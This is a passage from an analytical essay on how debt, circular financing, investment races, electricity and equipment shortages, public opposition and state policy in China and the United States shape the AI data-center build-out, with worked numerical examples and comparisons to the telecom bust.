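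Lenders became more willing to finance CoreWeave between 2023 and 2025. The company paid 9.62 percentage points above the benchmark rate on a $2.3 billion loan in 2023, but only 4 points above it on a $2.6 billion loan in July 2025, which it took out to equip itself for a contract with OpenAI. That month it also sold $2.6 billion of bonds without collateral, at 9 percent interest.

Even with cheaper loans, CoreWeave's interest expense in the third quarter of 2025 was $311 million, six times its operating profit of $52 million, on revenue of $1.36 billion. A company in that position can keep growing only if it keeps borrowing or selling shares. If cost restrained any company, it should have restrained CoreWeave by then. CoreWeave did cut its capex plan for the year in November 2025, from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion, but it did so because a developer was late in finishing data centers,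 not because lenders had refused it money.

Loans to CoreWeave are vulnerable if its customers can't pay. By September 2025, OpenAI had signed contracts with CoreWeave worth up to $22.4 billion, and OpenAI was spending investors' money. CoreWeave's lenders had therefore taken on the risk that those investors would stop funding OpenAI, which they could not judge from CoreWeave's accounts.

Oracle has the same exposure on a far larger scale. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) lists a reported $300 billion contract for Oracle to supply OpenAI with computing over five years, on undisclosed terms. That averages $60 billion a year, while OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at $40 billion a year. Oracle has to pay for much of the capacity before OpenAI starts paying to use it. Unlike CoreWeave, Oracle has an established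 software business. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) similarly distinguishes, across the whole industry, cloud companies with strong balance sheets from data center developers exposed to power shortages and uncertain chip lifespans.

### How the money goes around: Nvidia and OpenAI

In some deals, the supplier also helps fund the customer, an arrangement known as circular financing. In the best-known example, Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI to help it build data centers, and OpenAI said it would fill them with millions of Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, acknowledged that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia" (Takshashila Institution, *The AI Investment Cycle*, 2026).

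With invented numbers, one round of such a deal might go like this:

1. Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion for new shares.
2. OpenAI, or a data center company working for it, borrows another $25 billion.
3. The $35 billion buys Nvidia chips, which cost Nvidia $10 billion to make.
4. OpenAI rents out the use of its models, and its customers' payments have to cover the running costs and the loan.

Nvidia ends the third step with $15 billion more cash than it started with, and it also owns part of OpenAI. Even if those shares became worthless, Nvidia would have come out ahead, as long as OpenAI could not have bought the chips without its help. The lenders are in a worse position because their $25 billion went to Nvidia, and they get it back only if the fourth step works. The arrangement depends on customers from outside the circle, as it would without Nvidia's investment, but the investment lets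 building start before those customers exist.

The 2025 announcement was a non-binding letter of intent, and in February 2026 OpenAI announced a smaller Nvidia investment of $30 billion as part of a wider funding round. Such changes are a reason to distrust the totals quoted for all the interlinked deals. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry* describes the estimates of more than $800 billion and of $1.15 trillion as sums of items with very different legal weight.

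Suppliers can also pay with their own shares. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as part of a deal for OpenAI to buy AMD's chips. The shares are effectively a discount, which is worth most when AMD's share price is high. In another variation, Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic, which rents computing from Amazon.

Goldman Sachs estimated that circular deals could account for up to 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue by 2027, according to Takshashila Institution. If these deals ended, the loss would hurt Nvidia but leave at least 85 percent of its revenue, though some of the remaining buyers are borrowing too. The deals may have a more serious effect on who carries the risk. The investor David Cahn, in *Circular Deals & Supply Chain Dynamics*, argues that in 2025 the risk of building too many data centers moved from the big cloud companies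 to chip makers and to newer cloud providers such as CoreWeave. If he is right, the companies that took on this risk are less able to absorb a loss, or would see their sales and the value of their investments fall together.

In the extended equations, a supplier's investment is an unusually unreliable part of g, because the supplier's ability to invest depends on the boom that its investment helps sustain.

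### The BIS model of an investment race

Lenders and suppliers might still be right to fund the build-up if the industry is building the right amount, but *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) gives a reason to expect it to build too much. The paper, published by the BIS in July 2026, models firms competing for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue. A firm improves its chances by committing more capital than its rivals. Some of the revenue it gains this way is new to the industry and the rest is taken from rivals, but the firm has no reason to care which.

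A much simpler contest than his shows the mechanism. Suppose five firms invest a total of X billion dollars and together earn 20√X billion dollars in revenue, so each extra dollar invested adds less revenue than the one before. Each firm's share of the revenue equals its share of the investment. If the five acted as one, they would invest until another dollar brought in only one more dollar of revenue, which happens at X = 100. Each would then invest $20 billion and receive $40 billion in revenue.

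Now let one firm add a billion. The industry's revenue rises by about $1.0 billion, but the firm's own revenue rises by $1.8 billion, because it takes the other $0.8 billion from the other four. It has every reason to go ahead, and so do they. The firms stop only when the total reaches $324 billion:

| $ billion | Five firms acting as one | Five firms racing |
|---|---|---|
| Total investment | 100 | 324 |
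| Total revenue | 200 | 360 |
| Revenue minus investment | 100 | 36 |
| The same, if revenue is 20 percent lower | 60 | −36 |

The last line matters most to lenders. Firms that invest jointly can absorb a 20 percent revenue shortfall with a wide margin left, whereas the racers lose money once the shortfall exceeds 10 percent. BIS reports the same pattern from Rungcharoenkitkul's model. As competition drives up capital spending, the sector's total surplus shrinks, and in adverse scenarios it turns negative.

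In his model, unlike in the example, firms can commit early to get a head start, before they know how productive the technology will be, which makes a bust more likely. They can also finance the investment with debt and with circular stakes in one another. If revenue then disappoints, indebted firms have to sell equipment that has little use outside AI, mostly to rivals who are also short of money.

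Debt makes such sales much larger. Suppose a company has data centers worth $100 billion and debts of $60 billion, and its lenders limit debt to 60 percent of the data centers' value. If that value falls to $70 billion, the company must sell $45 billion of data centers and repay debt with the proceeds to get back to 60 percent. A company that had borrowed only $30 billion, with a limit of 30 percent, would need to sell about $13 billion. The sales push prices down further, which puts the next borrower over its limit. Actual loan contracts are often less strict, but a company that needs to replace an old loan faces much the same problem, because the new lender will base the loan on the data centers' reduced value.

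Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's numbers using company accounts and the terms of disclosed deals. In what *The AI investment race* calls a conservative baseline, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. They invest around three times the efficient amount when demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy only a little more when AI gets cheaper. He also found that one firm's failure can bring down others through the financial links between them, especially in a more concentrated network.

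If companies invest 1.5 times the efficient amount, a third of their investment exists only because of the race. For the four cloud companies' planned capex in 2026, that third would be roughly $240 billion. Growth rates alone cannot show how much of the building comes from rivalry. The $240 billion figure would, but it is an estimate rather than a measurement because it depends on assumptions about the prize.

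Several things could make the true figure lower. The market may not be winner-take-most. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing side by side, and many businesses use both. The incentive to rush would be weaker in a market with several lasting winners, though some of the problem would remain, since the five firms in the simple example overspend without any of them dominating. Companies also learn from each other's research without paying for it, and economists usually expect too little investment in such cases. Customers gain from overbuilding too, because it makes AI cheaper, so an estimate that undercounts their gains will set the efficient level of investment too low.

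Rungcharoenkitkul also finds that the boom can last only if the technology produces strong results. He grants that potential demand is "clearly vast", as quoted in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*. Revenue growth since then points to strong results. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $10 billion in the first. That growth makes a bust less likely for now, though it also encourages everyone to build more.

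A second academic paper, *Over-accumulating AI* (2026), starts from a theory of capitalist crisis and also argues that competition compels AI firms to invest. Both arguments rest on how competing firms are expected to behave, so their agreement adds little evidence that firms are building too much.

### The telecom boom and bust, 1996–2002

Telecommunications companies ran a similar race a generation earlier, and their lenders stopped it. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American telephone markets to new competitors just as the internet was taking off. Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but a popular claim that it was doubling every hundred days encouraged companies to rush to lay fiber-optic cable. The industry's annual investment in the United States roughly doubled between 1996 and 2000, to more than $100 billion.

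Taipei Times (2026) argues that the dot-com boom was less dangerous than it looked because investors paid for it mainly with equity. That may be true of the websites, but the network builders borrowed heavily. In July 2002 Michael Powell, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told the Senate that the telecom sector owed about $1 trillion and had lost about $2 trillion of its market value.

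Equipment makers had also lent to their customers. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that sold wireless connections to offices, to build a network largely with Lucent's equipment and services. Lucent recorded the sales while Winstar ran up losses. When Lucent refused a further advance in 2001, Winstar went bankrupt within weeks, and a competitor, IDT, bought its main assets that December for $42.5 million. Because Lucent had lent its own money, it lost both a customer and a loan. A supplier that takes shares in a customer, as Nvidia did, isn't waiting for repayment, but it can still lose the customer.

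Bigger failures followed. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fiber network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom, whose managers had falsified its accounts, filed in July with about $41 billion. By 2003 the industry's investment was about half its 2000 level. Demand for data kept growing throughout, but the builders failed because their revenue grew more slowly than their debts required. Once lenders noticed, companies that needed new loans could not get them.

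The cables remained in the ground. Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for a controlling stake in Global Crossing, whose network had cost more than $10 billion to build. With so little invested, an owner could charge low prices and still make a profit. The fiber later carried broadband traffic, and better equipment at each end let the same strands carry far more data. *AI speculative boom* (Johnson and Novelli, 2025) draws on the historian Charles Kindleberger to distinguish booms that leave something useful behind, such as railways, from those that do not. The telecom boom clearly belongs with the railways, even though its lenders lost money.

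AI data centers would probably leave less behind after a bust than telecom networks did. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, argue that the telecom bust let new companies buy long-lived networks cheaply, and that short-lived chips would offer no such opportunity. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the useful life of an AI chip at one to three years, well below the six years that Alphabet assumes for its servers. That estimate may be too short, since it rests partly on the view of one unnamed Google engineer, and customers were still paying for older chips in 2026. Even so, if demand stalled for five years, most of the value of the equipment would be gone, and equipment makes up about three quarters of a data center's cost, according to the rule of thumb that Aldasoro and colleagues use. The buildings and grid connections would remain, and where electricity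 is scarce, the connections might be the most valuable part of the purchase.

The telecom precedent also suggests that an AI slowdown could hurt the wider economy. Among the investment booms that Aldasoro and colleagues compare, the American technology boom of the 1990s was small relative to GDP but was followed by the largest slowdown. They judged the rise in AI investment to be about half the size of that boom, but they used 2025 figures, and spending has grown a great deal since.

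### When lenders change their minds

Telecom builders met hardly any resistance from lenders and investors until 2000, and then could not raise money at all. Fatigue, the cost restraint in arms race models, would have slowed them gradually from 1996. The pattern was different because lenders look more at a company's future revenue than at the cost of what it has already built.

A limit on borrowing, unlike a shortage of electricity, can drop below the level a company has already reached. Suppose lenders let a company's debt reach twice the revenue they expect it to earn next year. If the company owes $50 billion and they expect revenue of $40 billion, it can borrow another $30 billion, and its existing debt hardly slows it down. If a disappointing quarter then leads them to expect $24 billion, they will lend at most $48 billion in total, which is less than the company already owes. The company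 still has the same data centers and has lost no customers, but it has gone from growing fast to struggling to replace its old loans.

In the 1870s, American railroads that had borrowed heavily to build new lines offered more bonds than investors wanted. Many went bankrupt, and one of New York's biggest banks failed with them, as Econofact describes. The same could happen in the AI build-out through new channels. BIS reports that funds specializing in direct loans to companies have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15 percent of their portfolios. Some investors in these funds have been asking for their money back, which has forced some funds to sell assets. If the cloud companies cut back, according to Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning*, the engineering firms and data center developers that borrowed to keep up with them could struggle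 to repay, and the losses would reach the same funds. Zhang Tao, a BIS official whom Lichtenberg quotes, thinks that a correction could unfold "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes".

Nervous investors had not stopped the build-up by the end of November 2026. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week that month, according to Morningstar, but Anthropic still completed its share offering that week. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that swings in expectations about AI earnings had contributed to volatile markets, but that the damage had spread little from one market to another. The Bank expects AI companies to need even more financing in 2027. A refusal by lenders would be a harder test of the build-up, but that had not happened yet.

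If lenders and investors do pull back, several rivals could be hit in the same month, because they depend on the same lenders and the same hopes about revenue. That would calm a race in a way that fatigue on one side could not. A company that runs out of money alone falls behind its competitors, but if they all stop together, none loses ground to the others and each has less to react to.

Some builders would not stop, however. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft could still pay for construction with its own cash, while OpenAI needed its investors and CoreWeave had been relying on borrowed money. A Chinese builder with state funding might not stop either. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry* argues that the West's reliance on confidence would force it to cut back just as competition was getting harder.

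The companies that still had cash could then hire engineers from those that had run out and buy their chips and half-finished sites, as IDT bought Winstar's network. They would need to buy quickly, since the chips lose value every year. A credit bust might therefore halt most new building for a few years and still leave the strongest company with more computing power and fewer competitors than before.

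## Electricity and equipment shortages as limits on growth

A company with plenty of cash and willing lenders can still build only as fast as its suppliers deliver. 王 reports that in the third quarter of 2026, late deliveries of outside computing capacity left Microsoft's capital expenditure about $5 billion short of the planned $50 billion. Microsoft's business customers had signed contracts for $677 billion of services it had yet to deliver, 73 percent more than a year earlier, so weak demand did not cause the shortfall.

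The shortfall was small, about nine days of planned spending. But Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft also lowered its plan for all of 2026, so it evidently didn't expect to catch up by December. In November 2025, CoreWeave had cut its capex plan for the year by about 40 percent, also because of late data centers. A company that is waiting for equipment hasn't yet spent the money, so it can report better free cash flow than one that is building on schedule.

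### What is in short supply

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts. In April 2026 the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, about 3 percent of world demand. The agency's November projection was 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

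Reaching 1,000 would require growth of just under 16 percent a year, slightly slower than the 17 percent of 2025. Electricity use at data centers built for AI grew much faster, by 50 percent in 2025. The April report projects that it will triple by 2030, or grow about 25 percent a year, half the 2025 rate.

The IEA thinks slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding growth back, according to Asianet Newsable. Packaging joins a processor to its memory chips so closely that data can move between them at very high speed, and only a few factories can do it for the most advanced chips. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which the IEA expects to be in short supply until at least the end of 2027. Power equipment includes transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, and gas turbines. Turbine orders rose by 70 percent in 2025.

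More spending eventually increases the supply of electricity and equipment, but factories take years to build, and a manufacturer that expands for a boom risks owning an idle factory afterward. The IEA thinks these bottlenecks make the fastest growth scenarios less likely in the next few years. It sees room for faster growth after 2030, partly because companies are now investing to relieve the bottlenecks.

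### A race with capped growth

Fatigue grows with what a side has already built. A shortage instead caps how much the side can add each year, whatever it already has. Take two identical rivals with 100 units each, growing by 25 percent a year as in the earlier example, and suppose suppliers can add at most c units a year to each rival's total. While the rivals stay level,

dx/dt = the smaller of (k + r − a)x and c

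If c is 50, suppliers can deliver at most 50 units a year to each rival. When each rival has 100 units, it wants to add 25 a year, so the cap has no effect. After 2.8 years, each has 200 units and wants to add 50 a year, which reaches the cap. After that, the amount each rival wants to add keeps rising, but it still gets only 50 units a year.

| Year | No shortage | Total can rise by at most 50 a year | At most 80 new units a year, and 15 percent of the stock wears out |
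|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 349 | 311 | 295 |
| 10 | 1,218 | 561 | 421 |
| 20 | 14,841 | 1,061 | 508 |

With a cap of 50, growth turns from exponential to linear but never stops. The yearly growth rate falls to about 9 percent by year 10 and 5 percent by year 20. Raising the fatigue coefficient by 0.1 would instead cut the growth rate to 15 percent from the first day and hold it there. Rivals with the higher coefficient would have fewer units than capped rivals after ten years (448 against 561) but more after twenty (2,009 against 1,061).

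The last column shows what happens when part of the supply goes to replacements. At 200 units, 30 of the 80 new units replace worn-out ones, leaving the same 50 for growth. At 400 units, replacements take 60. Growth gradually stops at about 533 units, where the whole supply goes to replacements. A shortage of memory or packaging works like this, because chips age and their successors need the same scarce parts. A grid connection lasts much longer and can serve several generations of chips, so a shortage of connections is closer to the middle column. (Caspary's ceiling is different again, since it limits the total a side can devote to arms.)

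Once shortages of electricity and equipment cap growth, more revenue or greater fear of the rival can't increase it. Rivals can still outbid each other for a larger share of the supply, but this raises the price of capability and so lowers r for both. They can also reserve supply years ahead, which may be one reason Alphabet has signed so many long-term purchase commitments. Because supply reserved by one side is unavailable to the other, a shortage can intensify the rivalry even while it slows total growth.

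AI capability can still grow when electricity is capped, however, because each task is taking less energy. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Even if the work a company gets from each watt only doubled every two years, increasing its power supply from 10 to 15 gigawatts over five years would raise its output more than eightfold. Electricity use keeps growing despite these gains because customers are moving to video generation and AI agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a short text answer.

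### Northern Virginia: long queues for power

Northern Virginia has more data centers than any other place in the world. Bob Blue, chief executive of the local utility, Dominion Energy, told S&P Global that the company had connected about a gigawatt of data center capacity in each of the past three years. Utility Dive reports that a typical project takes four to seven years to be connected after requesting service.

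Requests have grown far faster than connections. Blackwell (2026), who runs Dominion's data center practice, counted 47 gigawatts under contract in July 2025. Tucker (2026) reports in *Dominion Pockets Profits During Proposed Sale* that the total was 53.8 gigawatts by the summer of 2026, including 5.3 gigawatts that Dominion had added that year.

Most of the 47 gigawatts was not a firm order:

| Stage of contract, July 2025 | Gigawatts | What the customer has committed to |
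|---|---|---|
| Engineering study | 30.1 | a $250,000 deposit, with no duty to continue |
| Construction | 7.1 | repaying Dominion's costs if the project stops |
| Electric service | 9.8 | the final contract, with collateral |

A $250,000 deposit is trivial for a project that may cost billions, so a developer can afford to hold a place in several queues at once. Connected data centers also use much less power than they contract for. Their combined demand at the 2025 peak was 4 gigawatts, about 40 percent of their contracted capacity. Dominion expects data center demand to reach 16.6 gigawatts by 2046, an average increase of only 0.6 gigawatts a year.

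Construction is slow even after a developer commits. Dominion's study takes 9 to 12 months, and the developer then has up to six months to request and sign the construction contract. Once Dominion orders the equipment with long delivery times, it typically needs about three more years to connect the site to power. Dominion also has to add power plants, and its latest long-range plan includes nearly 9 gigawatts of new gas plants, more than its whole gas fleet in Virginia today, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Dominion Talks Batteries, Plans 9 GW of Gas; Merger Nears Showdown* (2026).

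Local and state governments have added conditions but no general ban. In March 2025 Loudoun County, where most of the data centers are, began requiring county supervisors to vote on new ones. That August a judge voided the rezoning for a huge campus in neighboring Prince William County. Virginia's utility regulator created a separate customer class for very large users, who from 2027 must pay for at least 85 percent of the grid capacity and 60 percent of the generation they contract for, even if they use less. This should discourage speculative requests for power and leave other customers with less of the bill if a data center never fills up.

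### What the shortage does to prices

Northern Virginia belongs to a regional grid called PJM, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. Every winning plant receives the same price per megawatt, which depends on how supply compares with the demand PJM forecasts. Utilities pass the cost on to their customers.

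| Year of delivery, from June | Price per megawatt per day | Total cost, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $29 | 2.2 |
| 2025–26 | $270 | 14.7 |
| 2026–27 | $329 (price cap) | 16.1 |
| 2027–28 | $333 (price cap) | 16.4 |
| 2028–29 | $325 (price cap) | 16.4 |

In the July 2026 auction, the last in the table, PJM (2026) bought about 138,000 megawatts of capacity. At that volume, a price increase of $100 per megawatt-day costs customers another $5 billion a year, and most of it falls on people who use no more electricity than before. Data centers shift costs onto others mainly in this way. They pay for their own share of capacity, but their demand makes capacity scarce, which raises the price for everyone else too.

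*Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in capacity costs from the last four auctions to data centers, including $6.3 billion from the latest auction. Much of this is for data centers that don't exist yet. Energy Central's *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction* reports that unbuilt data centers accounted for $6.2 billion of the December 2025 auction's costs. Since some planned data centers will never be built, customers are partly paying to serve data centers that may never open. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay its next auction until it took data centers out of the forecast.

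Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, say that household bills in PJM's region have risen by about 20 percent, and they mainly blame PJM's auction design and its modeling of supply and demand, rather than data centers. They estimate that modeling errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data about this industry, which is a reason for some caution. The two explanations are compatible, since data centers made capacity scarce and customers might have paid much less for the same scarcity under a different auction.

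Capacity charges are also only part of an electricity bill. PJM's total wholesale costs rose by 46 percent to $56.7 billion in the months of 2026 that the monitor had covered by August, and data centers accounted for 9 percent of that total, according to Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*. The data centers' share was about $5 billion and the total increase was about $18 billion, so on these figures most of the increase had other causes.

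High prices have so far brought very few new power plants. The July auction attracted only 525 megawatts of new capacity and left PJM 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement. One reason is the price cap, which PJM agreed with the states' governors. Utility Dive's *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (2026) reports that without the cap the price would have been about $555 and the total cost $29.7 billion. It also cites an analyst who thinks new plants need "significantly more" than the capped price to be viable. The cap therefore saves customers $13.3 billion for that year but reduces future supply somewhat. Removing it wouldn't produce plants quickly, though, because PJM has been holding its auctions late, which leaves developers little time to respond.

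PJM is now trying to limit demand as well. Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation* describes a proposed rule that would let new data centers connect without bringing their own power supply, but PJM would cut them off first in a shortage. PJM also planned a special purchase of extra capacity.

Texas has no capacity auction, and its power plants earn money mainly by selling electricity, so forecasts of data centers that never open do less to raise bills in advance. A 2025 state law also lets the grid operator cut off large new users in an emergency, much as PJM has proposed. Asianet Newsable still lists Texas among the places where demand from planned data centers far exceeds what the grid can support.

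### Getting around the grid

A data center can avoid the queue by making its own electricity, usually from gas. An isolated site needs spare generators because it can't draw on a grid's other plants when one of its own fails. The IEA estimates that reliable on-site supply requires 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data center's demand.

Companies can easily afford to build gas plants for their data centers. Suppose a one-gigawatt data center full of chips costs $40 billion and gas generation costs $2.5 billion per gigawatt. Including spare capacity, the power plant would cost $3.3 billion to $4.3 billion, or 8 to 11 percent of the data center's cost. If the center earns $10 billion a year after running costs, opening four or five months sooner would pay for the plant. At such margins, even very expensive electricity would hardly slow construction.

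But the turbines are also scarce. The IEA isn't convinced that on-site gas is a faster route for the industry as a whole, and satellite images show that only about a fifth of the American projects have begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas by 2030, mostly in the United States. Its April projection implies that data centers will need about 53 gigawatts more on average by then, so on-site gas could cover at most a quarter to a half of the increase, and less after allowing for spare generators.

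Another shortcut is to build a data center next to an existing power plant. In December 2025 the federal energy regulator, FERC, told PJM to offer such sites several kinds of grid service, because PJM's existing rules did not fit them. Building next to a plant can save time on transmission lines, but it adds no generation if the plant was already supplying the grid.

Batteries can get a data center connected to the grid sooner. If the grid can serve a site in all but a few hours of the year, the owner can agree to use batteries during those hours instead of waiting for new power lines. AI data centers already need batteries to smooth their demand, which can swing by more than half of their capacity within a second. The IEA thinks they could install 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. Many sites also have backup generators. During a cold spell in January 2026, the Department of Energy's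 *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) order allowed the grid operator PJM to use these generators for a few days as a last resort.

Building abroad also takes time. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Such projects need American permission to export the chips, and they bring new risks. The IEA notes that attackers have already targeted data centers in conflict zones. Europe is not an easy alternative, because the IEA lists Denmark and Finland among the places where planned projects far exceed the grid's capacity.

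### How much of AI's cost do others pay?

If households pay two fifths of the market monitor's $6.3 billion, they each pay roughly $38 per person a year, or $8 a month for a household of two or three people. This overstates what customers other than data centers pay, because the $6.3 billion includes data centers' own payments. Some utilities are also raising the rates that cover their own investments. Dominion asked in 2025 for an increase of $8.51 a month for a typical household, and a rate increase has since added $137 million to its net income (DiGangi, 2026, *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase*).

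People notice an extra $8 on their monthly bills, but the builders gain little from it. The full $6.3 billion is less than 1 percent of what the four big cloud companies plan to invest in 2026, so they would probably build almost as fast if they had to pay it all themselves. Higher bills are also not inevitable. The IEA points out that where a grid has spare capacity, a large, steady customer can lower prices for everyone by sharing the fixed costs of power plants and lines. Northern Virginia is a bad case because its grid has so little spare capacity.

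Electricity customers pay more because of the shortage, and so do buyers of phones and computers, because memory makers have moved production toward AI chips.

### Public opposition as a form of fatigue

People who object to data centers are much like Richardson's grumbling taxpayers, because they bear a cost and collect none of the revenue. Their objections have also grown with the number of data centers, at least in Loudoun County, which welcomed data centers for years before it tightened its rules. Politicians and utilities have noticed the opposition. *2026 Q3 earnings roundup* (Lutz, 2026) reports that after the November 2026 elections, utility executives stopped boasting to investors about the data centers waiting to connect and talked about affordable bills instead.

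Local opposition has had a modest effect on building so far. The 48 projects it blocked or delayed in 2025, by the count Ferguson cites, were worth $156 billion. That is almost 40 percent of what the largest technology companies invested that year, but the projects would have taken several years to build, and some will still go ahead. Opposition often affects where a data center is built more than whether it is built, because a company that one county turns away can try another. The German Reich, by contrast, could ask only the Reichstag for money.

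Public opposition could still become a much stronger restraint. Companies can afford to settle complaints about electricity bills by paying the full cost of their power. They can't so easily settle complaints about noise, water or the loss of open land, and the IEA reports that surveys increasingly find people worried about what AI will do to their jobs. Those worries may grow as AI becomes more capable, even if companies pay the full cost of their electricity. If voters in enough states acted on them at once, companies would have no other counties to build in.

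## China and the United States: what governments pay for

Chinese data centers rarely wait years for electricity, but their owners can't buy all the chips they want. American companies can usually get the chips, as long as investors and lenders keep supplying money. A model of the race therefore needs a different fatigue coefficient (a and b) and reinvestment rate (r and s) for each country. Both governments influence these numbers, although neither pays for most of the AI its companies build.

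### Who pays for AI in China

Three companies dominate the spending. Alibaba runs online shops and China's largest cloud business, Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, and ByteDance developed TikTok. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Alibaba's capex was 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) and Tencent's was 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion). Their combined capex was less than a tenth of what the four big American cloud companies spent in the same quarter.

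Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was more than six times that of a year earlier, but the third quarter of 2025 had been unusually low. Over the first nine months of 2026, it rose by about 179 percent, to 166.2 billion yuan, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). Tencent expects spending to stay near this level through 2027. The spending has already made its free cash flow negative, according to Telecompaper's *Tencent Q3 revenues rise 8%*.

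Alibaba's accounts separate its AI business from its shops, which makes it possible to see how little AI customers contribute. The profits and losses below come from 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, and the cloud profit for April to June from 李, in *阿里Q2营收同比增9%略超预期*:

| Alibaba's adjusted profit, billion yuan | July–Sept 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and computing | 4.0 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
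| AI lab and apps | −3.4 | −13.9 | −10.5 |
| Together | +0.6 | −8.3 | −1.7 |

Adding the two lines is fairer than looking at the cloud alone, because some of the cloud's revenue comes from Alibaba's own AI lab, which pays it for computing. These profits are after depreciation, so the cash position is somewhat better. Even so, AI customers can have paid for only a small part of the quarter's 50.5 billion yuan of capex. Alibaba's shops earned 38.9 billion yuan, but all its operations together covered a little under a third of its capex. In August the company sold HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) of new shares to invest in AI.

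ByteDance is private, so its figures come from unnamed sources. It was considering capital spending of $70 billion for 2026, more than twice its 2025 total, according to Bianews' *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026). The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reports that its profit for the first half of the year fell to $20 billion even though revenue grew by about 30 percent. Lenders don't seem worried, since ByteDance set out to borrow $20 billion and banks offered so much that it raised the loan to $29.6 billion.

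### What the Chinese state adds

China's central government puts most of its AI funding into making chips. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of its national semiconductor fund (the "Big Fund") with 344 billion yuan, much of it from the finance ministry and state banks. In January 2025 it added a 60 billion yuan fund for AI companies. The two funds total about $60 billion, to be invested over many years, while ByteDance alone may invest $70 billion in 2026. It is therefore misleading to describe China's AI industry as state-funded, at least for data centers.

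The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering to cut large data centers' electricity bills by up to half if they used Chinese chips. In the equations, a fixed grant belongs in h, the second side's grievance term, while a discount that grows with the number of data centers raises s because it increases what each one earns.

Beijing also tells companies what to buy. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, regulators told China's biggest technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. In May 2026, ByteDance raised its capex plan by at least 25 percent and gave Chinese chips a larger share of it, partly to heed Beijing's call (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). The Chinese government is therefore causing part of the country's chip shortage.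 Companies get less capability for their money now, but their purchases help Chinese chip makers expand.

### Cheap models and thin revenue

Smaller developers have no shops or games to live on. Zhipu, also called Z.AI, and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses show how far they were from paying their own way:

| | Period | Revenue | Adjusted loss | Loss per 1 of revenue |
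|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | January–June 2025 | 191 million yuan | 1.75 billion yuan | 9.2 |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $53 million | $186 million | 3.5 |

OpenAI, by comparison, had an adjusted loss of about $1.10 for each $1 of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The Chinese figures predate the 2026 jump in demand, so they indicate where the two companies started rather than where they are now. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, is still private. It raised $500 million at the end of 2025, a tenth of what Anthropic spent on computing rented at short notice in the third quarter of 2026.

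Chinese developers' revenue is small partly because their prices are low. In late 2025 OpenAI charged $10 for a million tokens (word fragments) generated by GPT-5, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek charged 42 cents for the same number from its V3.2 model. Many Chinese developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer.

Suppose a million tokens cost 30 cents to produce. A company that is the only seller of a good model might charge $2 and keep $1.70. If anyone can download the model and sell its use, competition might push the price down to 40 cents, leaving the developer 10 cents on each million tokens it still sells. It would then have to sell 17 times as many tokens to pay for the same training.

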